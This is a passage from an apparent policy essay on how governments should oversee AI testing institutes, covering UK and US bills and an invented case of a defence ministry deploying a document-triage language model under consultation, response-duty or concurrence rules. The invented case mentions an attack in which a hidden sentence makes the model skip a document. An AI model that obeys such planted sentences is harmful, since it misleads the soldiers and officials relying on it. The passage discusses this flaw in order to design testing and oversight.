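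Governments normally reply to a committee's report within two months, so a reply to this one would be expected by mid-January 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a partial response on 30 November, when the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned him about AI. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) thought that Burnham had adopted many of the report's principles. The measures 10 Downing Street announced were still voluntary for companies.

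Other MPs want to go much further. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can get round human authorities and seriously damage British security. The bill would have the government monitor and restrict the materials needed to build it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill has no government support, and bills of this kind rarely become law.

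### Answers, agreement and delay

No prominent bill in either country yet includes a duty to answer an AI institute. In the United States, H.R. 9363 already lets the director send recommendations to the National Security Council, and Congress could add a sentence requiring the council, or the agency concerned, to reply in writing within 15 days.

House Republicans came close to the idea in November with the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI, and recommend ways to prevent more of them. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* lists published criteria for choosing cases and regular oversight by Congress, but no deadline for anyone to respond to the board. If the bill sets no deadline, the board would resemble the National Transportation Safety Board but lack its most useful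 rule.

The strongest American proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before releasing them, and again after substantial changes, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities, and could take 30 more. Companies generally could not deploy a model until they had carried out the NSA's recommendations.

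If the government missed the deadline, the company could go ahead. This would stop an understaffed agency from blocking a model by being slow, but an agency with too many models to review would lose the power to decide on some of them. The Department of Commerce would write the detailed rules, but the NSA would conduct the review, and the bill gives the department's own testing center no comparable role.

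Cantwell, who may lead the Senate's commerce committee from January, published a different plan in October. NIST would write safety standards for models that could cause a catastrophe, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers would have to give qualified testers the access they need. The plan would suit the center because NIST, its parent agency, would set the standards and the center's staff could do some of the testing.

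All these plans concern what companies may release. None would require a defence ministry to get an institute's agreement before using a model, so the effects of such a rule have to be worked out from an example.

### An invented case: ten days or thirty

Suppose a defence ministry wants to give an army brigade a language model that reads captured documents and picks out anything urgent. The brigade leaves in 10 days, but the institute needs 30 to test the model. After four days, the institute has found that an enemy can make the model skip a document by hiding a sentence in it, but it does not yet know how often this works or whether the supplier can fix it.

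One of three rules could apply to the ministry. A consultation rule would require it to ask for the institute's view. A duty to respond would also require it to give a signed answer, with reasons, to each formal recommendation within five days, and it could not use the model until it had done so. A concurrence rule would require the institute's agreement, but in an emergency the defence minister could personally override a refusal for 30 days. The minister would have to tell a parliamentary committee with security clearance about the override within two days.

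| Day | Consultation | Duty to respond | Concurrence with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The ministry asks for the institute's view | The ministry asks for the institute's view | The ministry asks for the institute's agreement |
| 4 | The institute reports the flaw and advises waiting | The institute recommends waiting or, failing that, having a person read every document too | The institute refuses to agree before it has finished testing |
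| 9 | The project's senior official decides to go ahead | A named official refuses to wait but accepts the second reader | The project team asks the minister for an override |
| 10 | The brigade gets the model | The brigade gets the model, with a second reader | The minister signs, and the brigade gets the model |
| 12 | Nothing is due | Nothing is due | The committee must know of the override by now |
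| 30 | The institute sends its full report | The institute sends its full report, with new recommendations | The institute agrees, sets conditions or refuses |
| 35 | Nothing is due | The ministry's second answer is due | Nothing is due |
| 40 | Nothing is due | Nothing is due | The override ends; without agreement, the ministry withdraws the model or the minister signs again |

The brigade gets the model on day 10 under all three rules. The rules differ in how soldiers use it, who has signed for it and what happens once the tests are complete.

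Of these designs, consultation leaves the least complete record, because the institute has a copy of its warning but the ministry need not write down why it went ahead. The ministry can also evade the rule by consulting the institute too late for it to find anything. The institute can protect itself from blame by sending a list of every conceivable risk, but such a list would not help anyone prevent an accident.

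When officials must respond to the institute's recommendations, the file contains the recommendation, the official's reasons and the agreed safeguard. If soldiers later walk into an ambush because the model skipped a document, an inquiry can find out who knew about the flaw. The ministry might call the deployment a "trial" to avoid the rule, but defining "use" to include trials with real soldiers would prevent this. It might also write "operational necessity" on every refusal. The institute can abuse the rule too, by making a formal recommendation about each minor worry until nobody at the ministry reads them properly. Limiting the number of open recommendations would discourage this.

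Concurrence produces the fullest record, with a refusal, a minister's signature and a date on which the minister must decide again. It also creates the strongest reasons to cheat. A ministry could declare every project urgent and renew each override, or present a new model as an update to one the institute has already accepted. The institute has a reason to be slow, because nobody will blame it for an accident with a model it never approved. Its managers might also approve everything to stay on good terms with a powerful ministry. To limit delays, Parliament could treat silence after 30 days as agreement, much as the Gottheimer bill does for the NSA. To limit overrides, it could require a vote of the committee for a second renewal.

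The most useful step in this example might be for the institute to test the commercial model underneath the ministry's system in advance, which would need no new law. The institute could then spend the 10 days on captured documents alone and perhaps finish in time.

### Would a veto blur responsibility?

The ministries' main argument against a veto is that a general and the institute could each blame the other for a failure. The British committee also wanted clear responsibility, so it insisted that ministers who answer to parliament should decide how much risk is acceptable.

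The best reply is that a legislature can limit what the institute has to agree to. The institute could certify that the tests were adequate, list the known faults, and let the ministry judge whether the military benefit justifies the risk. The institute would then be responsible for failures the tests should have caught, and the ministry for failures the institute had described. The US military already uses shared approval, since several senior Pentagon officials must agree before an autonomous weapon enters development. But those officials all work for the defense secretary, who can settle their disputes quickly, while an outside institute and the ministry have no common superior below the head of government.

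The objection is therefore strong against a veto that nobody can override, but much weaker when a minister can override it, because the minister who signs the override has accepted responsibility in writing.

### Would companies stop cooperating?

The more practical concern is that companies would cooperate less. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the UK institute gets early access because developers respect it. A company that shows testers an unprotected model trusts them with its weaknesses. If those testers could also delay a launch worth billions, the company's lawyers would advise it to share as little as possible.

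A parliament could make access to models compulsory, so that the institute no longer depended on goodwill. But a British law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 in September if American officials had asked Anthropic to keep the model in the United States. Britain could also ban a model from its market until the institute had tested it. The company might then launch later in Britain, which would delay not only tools that threaten the networks of British hospitals and banks but also tools that defend them.

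Separating the tester from the regulator, as the Commons committee proposes, and barring the use of companies' information to regulate them, as H.R. 9363 would, both offer companies some reassurance. But the two proposals conflict, because the British regulator is supposed to act on the institute's evidence, while the American bill would keep some of the center's evidence away from regulators. A compromise might let a regulator use a company's information only when it shows a danger of mass casualties or a comparable disaster.

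The fear of losing access is more justified in Britain than in the United States, where most leading developers are based and cannot easily avoid a federal law. It is least justified for models that a ministry buys, because the ministry can make access a condition of the contract.

### Does law age too fast?

In the more than five months after H.R. 9363 was introduced, the full House did not vote on it, and Anthropic launched two new versions of Mythos. A law that described dangerous models in detail could be out of date before officials published guidance on it. South Korea's computing-power threshold has this problem. Engineers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing power, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold.

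Legislators can reduce this problem by leaving technical definitions to officials. South Korea sets its threshold by presidential decree, so the government can change it without going back to parliament. H.R. 9363 would give the center's parent agency 180 days to publish a definition of the systems it covers, working with intelligence and cybersecurity officials, and the center's director could then have it updated. The bill would also expire after five years, which would force Congress to review the whole arrangement. But officials who can update a definition can also narrow it to please a company, and opponents could end the center by letting the law expire.

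The objection applies much less to rules about how public bodies deal with each other. For example, a duty to answer a warning within five days doesn't depend on what the model can do or how its makers trained it. The deadline may need shortening as models change more often, but Parliament could let a minister shorten it by order and keep for itself the power to extend it.
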